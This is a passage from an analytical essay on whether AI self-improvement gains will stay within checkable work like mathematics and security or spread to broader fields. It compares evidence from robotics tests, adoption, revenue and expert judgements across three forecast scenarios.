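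The same results fit quite well with the view that gains will stay within checkable work. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a researcher can show that a security flaw is real by exploiting it. Gains in mathematics are also weak evidence that *self-improvement* spreads. Hilton thought superhuman mathematics was plausible even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research, because developers can train for it directly.

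There is less evidence for the rest of science. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the preprint server arXiv did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It came out in June, before most of the year's mathematical results, so it is weak evidence about the latest models. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's results as of October, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would become useful once people understood them. Hilton expects the effect on experimental science to be limited, because a lack of proofs isn't usually what slows it.

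### Lack of ability or slow adoption?

Robotics gives some idea of how well language models work outside text. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is impressive for a model that isn't a specialised robot controller, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI gains nothing outside research and mathematics. But a robot that failed 39% of the time would be useless for most jobs. The tasks were also defined in advance and simulated, so the results don't show how well the model would handle a real, cluttered kitchen.

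That test didn't depend on anyone choosing to adopt AI, so the failures reflect what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with the tools it had. Evidence from the economy is much harder to interpret. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how fast models improve from how fast they affect society, which depends on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks. If executives reported that AI had barely changed their companies' productivity, the cause could be that the models were too weak or that the companies hadn't reorganised their work to use them.

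Slow adoption and limited ability are easier to tell apart at companies that are keen to use AI. Naam's comparison implied that OpenAI's best models in September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of only about 12 minutes on the company's own work. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for this, because OpenAI is keen to use AI. A hospital could run a similar test by giving an AI system full access to a sample of past cases and asking doctors to judge its advice without knowing who wrote it. If the AI did as well as the hospital's own doctors but nobody used it, the obstacle would be adoption. If it did badly, the obstacle would be the AI's ability, and better sales and training wouldn't help much.

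AI revenue reflects both adoption and ability, and it has grown faster than some sceptics assumed. Hilton estimated how long broad automation might take using OpenAI's forecast that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year. By Todd's count, OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year. Customers are evidently finding uses for AI, but some of that money pays for programming, and the totals don't show how much comes from work that is hard to check.

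### Three ways it could go

AI might speed up research for a while and then run out of things it can improve. This would happen only if good ideas became scarce faster than AI got better at finding them, or if some part of the work that AI can't do came to limit progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), has a similar worry about mathematics, saying that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that these problems could become scarce.

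A fall in the number of problems solved wouldn't prove that the spurt was over, though. If AI had solved 32 of 100 problems and then solved the same share of the remaining 68 in the next six months, it would solve only about 22 without having slowed down. The remaining problems are probably harder, too. Better evidence that the spurt was over would be new models costing more and achieving less than their predecessors on problems nobody had tried before.

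AI might keep speeding up its own improvement for years while gaining much less at tasks that are hard to check. For this to happen, checkable research would have to be enough to sustain this acceleration, and gains in training would have to carry over less and less to other work. Companies would also have to be unable or unwilling to buy the data and expertise that other fields need. This last condition is the hardest to believe, since a more profitable company could afford more of both. Regulation could keep AI out of some fields, but probably not all of them at once.

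**A narrow phase followed by broad gains.** AI might first master work whose results can be checked, then spread to other fields through training environments, deployment or better learning on the job. Hilton's forecast includes a narrow phase of several years in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs, while the world economy grows by less than 10% a year. Patel expects broad gains to come quickly, with AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Reed expects AI to spread more slowly, through real businesses. Cunningham and colleagues also expect feedback loops that run through the economy to be slower than those inside a laboratory.

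The table shows what each possibility would look like. Comparisons of research progress should hold staff and chips fixed, or at least adjust for them.

| What to measure | A spurt that ends | A lasting loop in checkable work | A narrow phase, then broad gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of gains in training efficiency | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising | Keeps rising for at least some years |
| Work that experts have to judge, such as legal advice | Improves at about the old pace | Improves at about the old pace over several generations of models | Improves at about the old pace, then faster in one field after another |
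| Expert hours needed to teach AI a new field | Stay high | Stay high | Fall |

All three could look the same for the first year or two. The most useful early sign may be the number of expert hours needed to bring a model up to a fixed standard in a new speciality, because it could start falling before AI becomes good at most jobs. Companies that build training environments could measure this now, with other experts judging the work. If the hours fell sharply from finance to law to medicine, a lasting narrow loop would look unlikely. Reed's view would look much more plausible if each field took as much expert time as the last.

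A narrow phase followed by broad gains seems the most likely of the three, mainly because companies have the money and the motive to extend AI to other work. How long the narrow phase would last is much less certain. A spurt of self-improvement could also come first and end before AI made it much cheaper to train AI systems in other fields.

The evidence counts most against the strong form of the narrow thesis, in which AI gets better at AI research and hardly improves at anything else. Mathematics, security and robot control have little to do with training language models, yet AI can now do useful or impressive work in all of them. A defender could redefine the narrow domain as everything that is easy to check, but that already includes a lot of valuable work. The evidence counts less against the weak form, in which other abilities improve but not at a faster rate, because nobody has yet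 shown that progress has sped up on work that only an expert can judge.
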